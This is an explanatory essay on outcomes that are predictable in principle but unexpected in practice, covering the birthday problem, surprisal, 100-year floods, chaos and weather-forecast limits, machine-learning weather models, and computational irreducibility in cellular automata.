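# Predictable in principle, unexpected in practice: foresight and surprise in complex systems and advanced AI

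## What does it mean for an outcome to be predictable but unexpected?

An outcome is predictable but unexpected when it follows from facts and rules available beforehand, yet the people concerned thought it unlikely or never considered it. Weather and flood forecasters, mathematicians, insurers and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) encounter such outcomes. The birthday problem is a simple example in which all the relevant information is available.

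How many people must a room hold before two of them are more likely than not to share a birthday, counting day and month but not year? The answer is 23, which gives a 50.7% chance. Stewart (1998), in *What a Coincidence!*, gets there through the opposite event, that all the birthdays differ. Let people enter one at a time, and assume 365 equally likely dates. The second person has 364 dates that avoid a match, the third has 363, and the 23rd has 343. The chance that nobody matches anybody is therefore

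$$\frac{364}{365}\times\frac{363}{365}\times\cdots\times\frac{343}{365}\approx 0.493,$$

and the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.493 = 0.507. With 22 people the product is still 0.524. Real births cluster in some months, but clustering only makes matches more likely, and not by enough to change the answer.

Robert Matthews, a journalist and mathematician, and Fiona Stones of Granada Television tested the result on football matches, where two teams and a referee make 23 people. In six of ten Premier League matches played on 19 April 1997, at least two people on the pitch shared a birthday.

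People tend to overestimate how large a group must be to have an even chance of a shared birthday. When Matthews and the psychologist Susan Blackmore asked university students, the answers centred on 385, according to Stewart, although a match is already certain with 367 people. Wilkie (1995), in *Why chance is no coincidence*, reports a different typical answer from the same survey, about half of 365, "say 186". Even that is eight times the correct answer of 23. An exercise in a Washington State University textbook shows a similar error. Students guess on average that about 15% of Major League Baseball teams had a shared birthday on the roster in 2018, when about 60% did.

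Stewart attributes the surprise to people focusing on the number of people instead of the number of pairs. Twenty-three people form 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs, and each pair is a chance of a match. He also suspects that people answer a different question: how many others it takes before somebody shares *their own* birthday. That takes 253 people. Stewart calls the reappearance of 253 a coincidence, but only the exact agreement seems to be one, since a match takes roughly 253 chances at odds of 1 in 365 in both cases.

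### Predictable by whom, and from what?

The result of the birthday problem is about as predictable as a result can be, because all its premises are common knowledge and the calculation takes a few minutes. Most cases are less clear, because whether an outcome is predictable depends on who is making the prediction, what information they have, how much computation they can use, and how detailed the prediction must be.

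*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting when AI systems will succeed or fail, builds this into a definition. Some things look unpredictable until a new method or more thought uncovers a pattern, so the paper measures unpredictability against a fixed family of predictors with a fixed budget of data, memory and computing time. In simplified form,

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_b}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat p, v)\right],$$

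where $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of predictors that the budget $b$ allows, $\hat p$ is a predictor's forecast, $v$ is what happens, and $S$ is a penalty for putting probability in the wrong place. $\mathbb{Q}$ is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family. A bigger budget can lower it while the world stays exactly as it was.

The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average score of 62.5%, so a passenger who knows only that score cannot tell them apart. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is, and a simple curve in that variable predicts them well. Another's depend on how foggy it is. Predicting the failures of two others takes both variables. For the last two, simple curves in winding and fog predict almost nothing, and finding a pattern, if there is one, would take a more complex predictor.

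An outcome is predictable in principle if a reasoner with unlimited data, time and computing power could derive it from the laws and the facts. Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows every law and every particle, is the classic example of such a reasoner. An outcome is predictable in practice if a real forecaster could derive it before the event with the data, methods and computing power available at the time. The birthday result is predictable in practice, while the weather on a given day next year is predictable in principle at most, because chaos magnifies every small measurement error. If the world contains true chance, even unlimited computation yields only a probability for some outcomes.

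Predictions also differ in their level of detail. A prediction in kind is that some outcome of a described class will occur, without specifying which, when or how. A prediction in detail identifies the particular outcome closely enough to exclude most alternatives. One of the ten football matches, Liverpool against Manchester United, had two pairs of players with shared birthdays, one pair on 1 August and the other on 21 January. From the number of people alone, a forecaster could give a 50.7% chance of at least one shared birthday among the 23 people, and Stewart puts the chance of exactly two coincidences at 11.1%. These are predictions in kind, because they don't identify the players or the dates. Anyone with the players' dates of birth could have predicted both coincidences in detail before kick-off.

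### Expectation and surprisal

Whether an outcome was predictable depends on information and reasoning, not on whether anybody expected it. Expectation here means the probability that a person or group actually assigns to an outcome beforehand, as shown by what they say, bet or prepare for. These signs can conflict. A homeowner may agree that the river will flood some day and still buy no insurance. Evidence of expectations is best collected before the event, because hindsight bias leads people to overstate afterwards how likely the outcome had looked.

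Surprisal turns an expectation into a measure of how unexpected the outcome was. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability:

$$s = -\log_2 p.$$

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has probability 1/1,024, therefore has a surprisal of 10 bits. Surprisal depends on whose probability is used. When a baseball roster turns out to contain a shared birthday, the surprisal is 2.7 bits for the student who gave it a 15% chance and 0.7 bits for somebody who gave it 60%.

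It depends just as much on the description of the outcome. For a room of 23 people:

| Forecast | Probability | Surprisal if it comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Some two people share a birthday | 50.7% | 1.0 bits |
| Somebody shares the birthday of one named person | 5.9% | 4.1 bits |
| Two named people share a birthday | 1 in 365 | 8.5 bits |
| Two named people share a birthday on a named date | 1 in 133,225 | 17.0 bits |

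A prediction in kind can therefore leave little surprise about the class and a great deal about the instance. To measure surprise fairly with the formula, one also has to choose how to describe the outcome before seeing it. Any particular sequence of ten fair coin tosses has a surprisal of 10 bits, but ten heads in a row surprises people and a jumbled sequence doesn't, because the jumbled sequence belongs to a large class, "some mixture of heads and tails", that everybody expected.

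Some surprisal remains however good the forecaster is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% every time has the best possible forecast, but still averages about 0.88 bits of surprisal per toss. The forecaster could do better only by learning something about the individual toss, which is impossible if the toss is truly random.

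### Four reasons why an outcome is unexpected

A predictable outcome may be unexpected because the data were too coarse, the derivation was too long, or nobody made it. Someone may have predicted the outcome, but others did not believe the prediction or act on it. Or a sound model may have correctly given the outcome a low probability, and it happened anyway. Several of these reasons can apply to the same event, but they call for different remedies.

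Coarse data limit how much a forecaster can work out by thinking harder. If she knows only that a room holds 23 people, she can calculate a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, but more calculation won't make her any surer. A list of their birth dates would give her the answer. American flood maps have a similar problem. According to the Institute for Disaster Resilient Texas' *What "100-Year Floodplain" Actually Means*, scientists draw the maps from stream gauges, topography and soil conditions, and revisions can take years, so many communities rely on information that no longer matches what people have built there.

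Sometimes people have all the data they need to predict an outcome but do not work out what the data imply. *Statistics and Common Sense* (2022) describes a survey of 340 students at Osaka University, 97% of whom could give the chance that a die shows four or less. The students also had to judge how likely a woman is to have a disease if she tests positive for it. The disease affects one person in 10,000, and the test is positive for 99% of those who have it and 0.5% of those who do not. Out of a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of these test positive, as do about 5,000 healthy people. Her chance of being ill is therefore 99 in roughly 5,100, or less than 2%. Only a third of the students got this right. A family that does not do this calculation will be surprised if she turns out to be healthy, even though that was the likely result.

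People can fail to work out a prediction even when it takes only addition. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports an experiment in which some participants saw the probability of an outcome as a single figure and others saw it split into parts. Those who saw the parts judged the outcome less likely overall, but only if they did not mention the total when explaining their answers. This fits well with the idea that they had not added up the parts, though people who do add them may simply be more careful in general. At the other extreme, some computer programs have outputs that nobody can obtain except by running them, because the derivation is too long rather than because anyone is careless.

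People may not expect an outcome even after a prediction of it has been published. Stewart notes that people tend not to believe the answer 23. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes homeowners who rely on their own experience when they decide each year whether to insure against floods. They grow more cavalier with each year that passes without one, although the official probability stays the same. In online experiments, more participants kept buying hypothetical flood insurance when they saw the risk added up over a long period than when they saw it one year at a time.

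### A good model and an unlikely flood

The remaining case is an outcome that somebody correctly modelled as unlikely but that happened anyway. Since the 1960s, the US flood insurance programme has worked with the flood that has a 1-in-100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. The US Geological Survey (USGS) explains that this chance is the same every year, whatever happened the year before. The USGS poster *100-Year flood* (2010) says that the popular name, "100-year flood", often confuses people. Many take it to mean one flood per century.

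The chance of escaping such a flood for one year is 0.99, and for 30 years running it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times:

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 1 - 0.74 = 0.26.$$

The government's flood-insurance page *Defining flood risks* gives a 26% chance of at least one flood over the life of a 30-year mortgage. That figure applies at the edge of the high-risk zone, where the yearly chance is exactly 1%, and houses nearer the water face a higher risk.

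So in each of the 30 years, the sensible forecast is that no flood will come, with 99% confidence. Yet there is better than a one-in-four chance that at least one of those forecasts fails. When the flood does arrive, its surprisal is 6.6 bits against the forecast for that year and about 1.9 bits against the forecast for the whole mortgage. This can happen without anyone having made a mistake. The arithmetic resembles that of the birthday problem, with 30 years in place of 253 pairs, and illustrates what Nautilus' *What Are the Chances* calls the law of truly large numbers, under which even extremely unlikely events become probable given enough opportunities.

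"It was unlikely and it happened anyway" is also the natural excuse for a bad model. If new building upstream has raised the true yearly chance of a flood from 1% to 2%, the chance over 30 years is 45%. Telling which yearly figure is right takes a long record rather than a single flood. If the stated 1% is right, about 100 of 10,000 house-years should bring a flood, and 200 would be hard to put down to luck, after allowing for the tendency of neighbouring houses to flood together.

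### Outcomes that nobody considered

A 1% flood has an estimated probability, which people can use to calculate the chance of one over 30 years, set an insurance premium or decide to accept the risk. An outcome that nobody considered has no estimated probability, which is different from having a very small one. Its surprisal is undefined because there is no probability to put into the formula. If we treat the omission as a probability of zero, the surprisal is infinite.

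A flood can be unexpected because a flood map's model gave it a low probability or because the model left out its cause. The Texas institute reports that up to 47% of flood damage falls outside the mapped floodplains. Some of that damage will be just beyond the boundary, where the modelled chance of a river flood is a little under 1% a year. But the maps rely heavily on river data and often leave out poor drainage, new development and storm surge. When a blocked drain floods a house far from any river, the model did not include that risk, so it gave no estimate of its probability.

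Even here "nobody" needs qualifying, because drainage engineers know that drains back up. The mapping method left out that possibility, and the buyer who relied on the map didn't consider it either. Whether an outcome has been considered, like whether it is predictable, depends on which person, group or model we mean. We can't give an advance example of something that no one has considered, because giving the example would mean considering it.

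## Why can a system with known laws be unpredictable in practice?

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect for which "nothing would be uncertain". Now called Laplace's demon, it is the standard for predictability in principle. To match it, a forecaster would need exact laws, exact data and unlimited calculation, and Laplace did not think people could come anywhere near it. Real instruments measure imprecisely and real equations leave things out, so a forecast can fail even when there is plenty of computing power. Some results also take too long to calculate even when the rules and data are exact.

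### How a small error grows

The logistic map is a rule simple enough for a pocket calculator:

$$x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n).$$

The logistic map is a rule that replaces a number $x$ with $4x(1-x)$ at each step. Ecologists have used it to model a population, with $x$ as a fraction of the largest possible size. If $x$ starts at 0.3, the next four values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. The rule contains no chance, so anyone who knows the starting value exactly can work out every later one. But starting at 0.3001 instead of 0.3 changes the value at the twelfth step from 0.55 to 0.15.

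A change of variable shows why. If $x=\sin^2\theta$, then $4x(1-x)=4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2 2\theta$, so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. An error of one part in 10 billion grows to the size of the whole range after about 33 steps, because $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33$. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately adds only $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ more steps. This rapid growth of small errors is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the best-known feature of chaos. It doesn't refute Laplace, because his demon knows the starting state exactly.

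The error in $x$ itself doubles only on average. The next step shrinks a small error whenever $x$ lies between 0.375 and 0.625, which happens about 16% of the time. The Lyapunov exponent measures the average growth rate over an infinitely long run. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, warns that people often misread a positive exponent as meaning that errors grow rapidly over any short stretch. Many chaotic systems have regions where errors shrink for a while, so a forecaster may do much better from one starting point than from another.

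Although the particular values become unpredictable, their long-run proportions do not. Repeated doubling spreads the angle evenly around the circle, so the share of time that $x$ spends below 0.1 is

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{0.1}\approx 0.205.$$

This holds for almost every starting value, with exceptions such as exactly 0.75, which stays at 0.75 forever. Someone who can't predict whether the 1,000th value will be below 0.1 can still predict that about 20.5% of the first million values will be.

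### When old information stops helping

Growing errors do not make the unpredictability of chaotic systems new, since the rule $x\to 2x$ also doubles every error and nobody calls it chaotic. Werndl examines several proposals for what is new and finds that each one either covers systems that are plainly not chaotic or misses some that are. The philosopher Peter Smith, for instance, suggested that chaos combines a predictable overall pattern with unpredictable detail. His proposal requires a system to settle into a smaller region, which some chaotic systems never do, and some systems that combine the two are not chaotic.

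Her own answer is about probability. She defines chaos as mixing, in which any set of starting states spreads through the possible states like a drop of ink in a glass of water. For any event $B$, and any region $A$ in which an earlier measurement placed the system, mixing means that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P(B\text{ now}\mid A\ \text{was true } n \text{ steps ago})=P(B).$$

In words, a measurement taken long enough ago leaves the probability of the event almost exactly where it would have been without the measurement.

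Suppose a forecaster knows that the logistic map started somewhere between 0.2999 and 0.3001, with every value in that range equally likely. She can be certain that the fifth value is below 0.1. But she can give only about a 20.5% probability that the 20th value is below 0.1, the same as somebody who knows nothing about the start. With $x\to 2x$, her measurement of the start always stays useful. If she knows that the start was between 1 and 1.001, then she knows that the value after 33 steps is between 8.59 and 8.60 billion. This range is nearly nine million wide, but it still rules out almost all other values.

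The argument depends on accepting mixing as the definition of chaos, which Werndl supports by checking that it classifies the standard examples correctly. For some of those examples, there is numerical evidence of mixing but no proof. Her conclusion also applies only to "sufficiently" distant events, and mixing alone doesn't specify how distant they must be. Meteorologists have spent sixty years trying to work that out for the weather.

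### Lorenz and the two-week limit

In 1963 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of convection, with three equations whose solutions diverge even from almost identical starting points. In this system, as in the logistic map, measuring the starting point more accurately always extends how far ahead it can be predicted, without a fixed limit. Each improvement in accuracy by the same factor adds about the same amount of time to the forecast.

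Lorenz reached a more pessimistic result in 1969, using a model of turbulence with many interacting scales. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread upwards in scale. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes five days to spread to the largest weather systems from those half their size, and that each step further down in scale takes half as long as the one above it. The total delay is then 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... days, which never exceeds 10 however small the eddy in which the error began. Measuring finer detail would extend the forecast by less and less, and never beyond ten days unless the measurements were perfect. Many meteorologists now use "butterfly effect" to mean this finite limit, although popular accounts use the name for any sensitive dependence.

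In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig describe simulations in which tiny disturbances grow quickly where there is convection, then spread until they affect even planetary-scale weather after about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week figure, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere and extrapolated from that rate.

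Later estimates are somewhat longer. One method is to run the same model twice from nearly identical states and time how long the two runs take to differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days. In detailed models, this takes about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics, according to Vonich and Hakim. Another study they cite found that reducing the error in starting data to a tenth of its current level would extend useful mid-latitude forecasts to about 15 days.

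Forecasting centres respond to chaos by making many forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and varies how the model treats processes too small to represent directly. If 35 of the 50 forecasts give rain, a simple reading is a 70% chance. A forecaster has reason for confidence when the forecasts agree, but can't predict the details when they scatter. Averaging the forecasts cancels some of their random errors, which extends measurable skill to about 23 days.

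### Could the limit be twice as long?

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on roughly 40 years of past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models at forecasts up to about ten days. They run fast, and researchers can trace how a change in the starting state would alter the forecast. Vonich and Hakim used these two properties to investigate whether any starting state would have produced a good forecast a month ahead.

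Researchers ran GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, from the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere on 732 occasions in 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then repeatedly calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error and reran the forecast with those changes. The changes were on average no larger than typical errors in the starting data, but they reduced ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. In 61 cases where the computation covered 32 days, the adjusted forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and were detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33 days.

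Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The paper claims only that such starting states exist. It argues that if small-scale errors made everything unpredictable after two weeks, no starting state should lead to a good forecast of the real atmosphere on day 30. According to the paper, the most natural explanation is that small-scale errors only weakly affect large-scale weather.

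Another explanation is that the adjustments corrected GraphCast's own mistakes as well as the data. A more accurate description of the atmosphere ought to help any good model, but when a second network, Pangu-Weather, started from the same adjusted states, its errors fell by at most 21%. That was on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the gap.

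In their follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Changing as few as 1,536 numbers, about 0.004% of those in the network, reduced the day-ten error by 71%.

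That is less surprising than it sounds, because a chaotic system magnifies small changes, and someone who already knows the outcome can find many small changes that lead to it. Success therefore doesn't show whether the data or the model was wrong. The authors now say they are less certain that the 30-day result points to a longer natural limit, because they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from correcting real errors and how much from fitting one known sequence of weather.

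They also tried a partial remedy, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. The gap between the two networks' improvements shrank from 64 percentage points to 10, and Pangu-Weather's average improvement rose from 14% to 21%. This makes it more likely that the accepted changes describe the real atmosphere, although the method would not filter out an error that both networks share.

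### Better forecasts from a model without butterflies

In GraphCast, as in other networks of its type, very small errors do not grow as fast as Lorenz's 1969 argument requires. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions.

They tested the idea on a later system of Lorenz's, with eight slow variables representing large-scale weather and 256 fast ones representing small-scale processes. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, did not show the butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data showed something like it, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with the version that steps forward 24 hours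 at a time, but for only 2.0 days with the one-hour version, in which the growth of small errors was much closer to what Lorenz's argument implies.

A network can forecast large-scale weather well by learning the average effect of small motions without reproducing the motions themselves. The absence of the butterfly effect in GraphCast is therefore poor evidence of its absence in the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can fairly reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, not another run of the same network. The dispute then depends on how much of the agreement between their forecasts and the real weather came from fitting. For now, the two-week limit looks less secure than it does in textbooks, but nobody has shown how to beat it with forecasts made in advance.

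If small errors grow too slowly in a network's forecasts, its ensembles may be too confident. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four recent systems designed to produce ensembles. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread of the forecasts grew realistically. The clearest failure was at around 400 kilometres, where the spread of NeuralGCM-ENS forecasts started too small and stayed too small. The test used a single starting date in June 2021, so it can't show how often this happens.

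### From weather to climate

Forecasters can still do well beyond two weeks if they predict less detail. Some parts of the climate system, such as ocean surface temperature, change slowly and continue to influence the weather long after the details of today's winds have stopped mattering. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, argue that neural networks do badly at this range because they are trained to reproduce fine details that nobody can predict. Their system forecasts only the slowly varying components. It performs about as well as the European centre's physics-based ensemble, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

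Climate forecasts go further and don't try to predict the weather on particular days. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 14 January ten years from now, but the range of January rainfall is well known from past records. This resembles the 20.5% in the logistic map, except that the logistic map's rule never changes, while rising greenhouse gas concentrations change the conditions that determine the climate's averages. Past frequencies are therefore no longer enough, and forecasters need a model that gets the new averages right.

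A model that forecasts weather well for ten days may fail over a longer run. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine weather networks for a simulated year. Some runs became unstable, some drifted away from realistic conditions and some lost the seasons. These failures come from errors in the laws built into the model, so better measurements of today's atmosphere would not fix them.

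### What if the laws are slightly wrong?

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that errors in the laws are worse than errors in the data. Its example is an apprentice who has the demon's unlimited computing power but neither its exact data nor its exact laws. Because she doesn't know the exact starting state, she assigns probabilities to a range of possible states and calculates how each would develop. If her laws were exact, the resulting probabilities would be as good as her data allowed, but even slightly wrong laws can make them badly misleading.

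Their example uses the logistic map as the apprentice's model. The true rule differs from it by a tiny amount. If $y=4x(1-x)$ is the model's next value, the true next value can be written as

$$0.98y+0.02y^2.$$

The apprentice's model and the true rule never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step, so a short test with ordinary instruments could easily miss the difference. But if the starting value is again between 0.2999 and 0.3001, the model gives a value between 0.01 and 0.10 after ten steps, while the true rule gives one between 0.24 and 0.46.

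The forecaster's predicted range doesn't overlap the correct one. She also had no warning, because all the states she follows obey the same wrong rule and agree with one another. She gave the true outcome a probability of zero, so its surprisal is infinite. Anyone who knew the true rule could have won money by betting against her forecast. This is worse than ordinary chaos, in which a forecaster with the right laws can at least see her uncertainty grow.

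Frigg and his co-authors apply the lesson to climate science, where every model is a simplification and people use model output to assign probabilities to quite detailed outcomes decades ahead. Some writers call the supposed general danger the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect.

### How far does the argument reach?

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments*, object that the example does not support so broad a conclusion, because it shows only that a slightly wrong model can mislead on one question at one time. To undermine a climate projection, a critic would have to show that the errors in actual climate models have a comparable effect on the projected quantity. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, add that the mathematics does not establish a general counterpart of the butterfly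 effect for errors in equations.

Dethier (2021) argues in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* that the comparison with chaos is irrelevant, because chaos-like behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small error in a model to produce a wrong result. It isn't necessary because an error can build up without chaos. For example, if a quantity grows by 2% a year and the model assumes 1%, the model's answer after a century is too low by a factor of 2.7.

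The apprentice's model shows why it isn't sufficient. In the long run, $x$ is below 0.1 about 20.7% of the time under the true rule and 20.5% of the time under her model. The same small error that ruins her forecast for the tenth step has almost no effect on her forecast of this long-run average, which is the kind of quantity a climatologist would ask about.

This seems to me a good reply to any claim that slightly wrong models are useless in general, but it is a weaker defence of detailed projections. The logistic map's average over all time is about the easiest thing for a slightly wrong model to get right. People planning flood defences want to know about heavy rain in one region over a few decades, while the climate is still changing, which falls somewhere between the tenth step and the long-run average. A model's errors may matter a great deal there. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite idealised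 data-driven models that leave out some variables and then respond wrongly when outside conditions change.

Checking a model against past data helps if the check covers the same quantity as the forecast. Success at predicting tomorrow's weather is little evidence that a model can predict the average temperature in 2060, and vice versa. Comparing models built in different ways also helps. For example, a comparison with Pangu-Weather revealed corrections that suited only GraphCast. But climate models share ideas, data and sometimes code, so they can all be wrong together. A forecaster who sees them agree may be in the same position as the apprentice who saw her many states follow one rule.

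## Why can a result surprise people who already know everything it follows from?

A cellular automaton is a grid of coloured cells with a rule that sets each cell's colour from the colours of nearby cells one step earlier. Weather forecasters start from imprecise measurements and use equations that leave things out, but anyone can know an automaton's starting grid and rule exactly. People who know both are still often surprised by what the grid does, because the consequences take work to derive. For some automata, nobody has found a quicker way to derive them than to run the rule.

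### A rule with a shortcut and a rule without one

In the early 1980s Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, studied a family of very simple automata. Each starts with a row of black and white cells and adds new rows one at a time underneath. A new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's left and right neighbours. Those three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the new cell's colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

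Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and each cell is the sum of those two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. So if row 0 has a single black cell, the later rows show which numbers in Pascal's triangle are odd. The cell $i$ places to the right of the centre in row $n$ is

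$$\binom{n}{r}\bmod 2,\qquad r=\frac{n+i}{2},$$

when $n+i$ is even, and white otherwise.

A theorem of the 19th-century mathematician Édouard Lucas makes this quick to calculate. When $n$ and $r$ are written as sums of different powers of two, the number $\binom{n}{r}$ is odd exactly when every power in the sum for $r$ also appears in the sum for $n$. For the cell 104 places to the right of the centre in row 1,000, $r$ = 552 = 512 + 32 + 8. All three powers appear in 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, so the cell is black. For the cell 200 places to the right, $r$ = 600 = 512 + 64 + 16 + 8. The 16 is missing from the sum for 1,000, so that cell is white. The theorem also gives the number of black cells in row one million without anyone having to draw the 999,999 rows in between. A million is the sum of seven different powers of two, so the row has exactly 2⁷ = 128 black cells.

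Rule 30 looks hardly more complicated than Rule 90. A cell turns black if its upper-left neighbour is black and the other two cells above it are white, or if its upper-left neighbour is white and at least one of the others is black. But because two black cells sometimes have the same effect as one, the pattern from several starting cells is not the sum of the patterns from each, unlike under Rule 90. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) compares the two rules on a row with only two black cells, one on each side of a white one. Under Rule 90 the middle cell stays white forever because its neighbours always match, but under Rule 30 it turns black at the third step.

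From a single black cell, Rule 30 produces a triangle with some regular stripes on the left and apparent disorder almost everywhere else. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the starting cell: whether it ever begins to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th cell always takes work that grows at least in proportion to $n$. Running the rule directly takes work that grows as $n^2$. The first billion cells show no repetition, and 500,025,038 of them are black. Under Rule 90, the same column is white in every row after the first.

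Parts of the Rule 30 triangle do have a shortcut. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, gives a formula for the cells seven places in from the right-hand edge. These cells repeat every 32 rows, and three tests like Lucas's determine the colour of any of them. He also proves that the period grows without limit further in from the edge. The centre gets one cell further from the edge with every row, so a formula for each fixed distance doesn't yield one for the centre column, and Wolfram's questions remain open. Nersissian distinguishes the work of using a formula from the work of finding it, and notes that a short formula may exist even if there is no bound on the work needed to find it.

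### Computational irreducibility

A formula can give the position of a single idealised planet after a million orbits around its star without simulating any of them. Wolfram uses this example in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* to explain why people expect a simple rule to have predictable results. He calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so finding its outcome takes as many computational steps as the process itself. Rule 90 is reducible, while Rule 30 seems to be irreducible, though nobody has proved it. The third prize question is about proving a precise version of that claim.

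Looking random is poor evidence that a process is irreducible. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives Rule 90 as an example of Wolfram's class of random-looking automata, for which Wolfram claimed that no shortcut exists. Yet Rule 90 has a shortcut that works from any starting row, because one can add up the patterns produced by each black cell in that row. The digits of π also look random. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, mathematicians assumed that finding a digit required calculating all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that skips them, although the amount of computation still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

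Tabatabaei Ghomi complains that Wolfram never says precisely what counts as a step, and shows why this matters with a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. A program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 2ⁿ − 1 additions to reach generation $n$, or 1,048,575 for 20 generations. A program that doubles the total needs 20 steps, and one that uses repeated squaring needs five multiplications. Someone who had seen only the slowest program might well think the process had no shortcut.

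One way to define irreducibility precisely is to compare how the work grows as $n$ increases without limit. Two programs can be equally efficient by this standard even if one always runs a thousand times faster, and the faster one can predict what the slower one will do. Irreducibility therefore doesn't prevent prediction in practice if a forecaster can run the rule faster than the process unfolds. It doesn't prevent prediction in principle either, since Laplace's demon can run every step.

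### Weak emergence

People often call a property of a whole system emergent when it seems independent of the system's parts even though it consists entirely of them. The philosopher Mark Bedau wanted a definition without mysterious extra forces. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), he defines a property as weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions. In a closed system without chance, the outside conditions are just the starting state. The definition doesn't depend on how suddenly the property appears, which is what most talk of "emergent" abilities in language models is about.

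Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway. It has a two-dimensional grid of living and dead cells, each with eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One can work out the future of some patterns by hand. A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three living neighbours and no cell outside has more than two. A glider, a pattern of five living cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. On an otherwise empty grid, it therefore moves 250,000 cells in a million steps.

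The R pentomino also has five living cells, but nobody has found a way to work out its future by hand. It expands irregularly, leaves debris and throws off gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the number of living cells will grow for ever is to run the pattern. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable arrangement that fits into an area of 51 by 109 cells, apart from gliders that have flown away.

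Even here, simulation alone isn't enough, because no finite run can show that something will never happen. It also takes reasoning to see that the remaining pieces stand still or repeat a short cycle and that the departing gliders will never hit anything. But nobody would have known which pieces to reason about without running the first 1,103 steps.

Bedau argues that human limitations don't explain this need for simulation, since even a calculator as powerful as Laplace's demon would have to simulate, only faster. For the R pentomino this is a conjecture, because nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Once someone has recorded the answer for one pattern, others can look it up, so the claim makes more sense for a method that has to work for many starting patterns.

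### Must an emergent pattern be a pattern?

The philosopher Nora Berenstain thinks Bedau's definition is too broad. Suppose a grid starts as a random scatter of living cells and remains one. Only a simulation can give its exact arrangement at step 500, so the arrangement counts as weakly emergent, even though it is not the kind of organised behaviour the concept was meant to pick out. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* also requires the state to be algorithmically compressible, meaning it has a description shorter than a cell-by-cell list.

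Berenstain illustrates compressibility with a patterned 12-by-12 grid that has 28 black cells. A full list takes 144 bits, one for each cell, and naming only the black cells can be shorter. But there are roughly 2⁹⁹ ways to place 28 black cells on such a grid, so about 100 bits are enough to identify any of them, including a haphazard one. Requiring only that an arrangement be compressible would therefore admit many that look like noise. Berenstain treats compressibility as a matter of degree, which helps, but this leaves open how much is enough.

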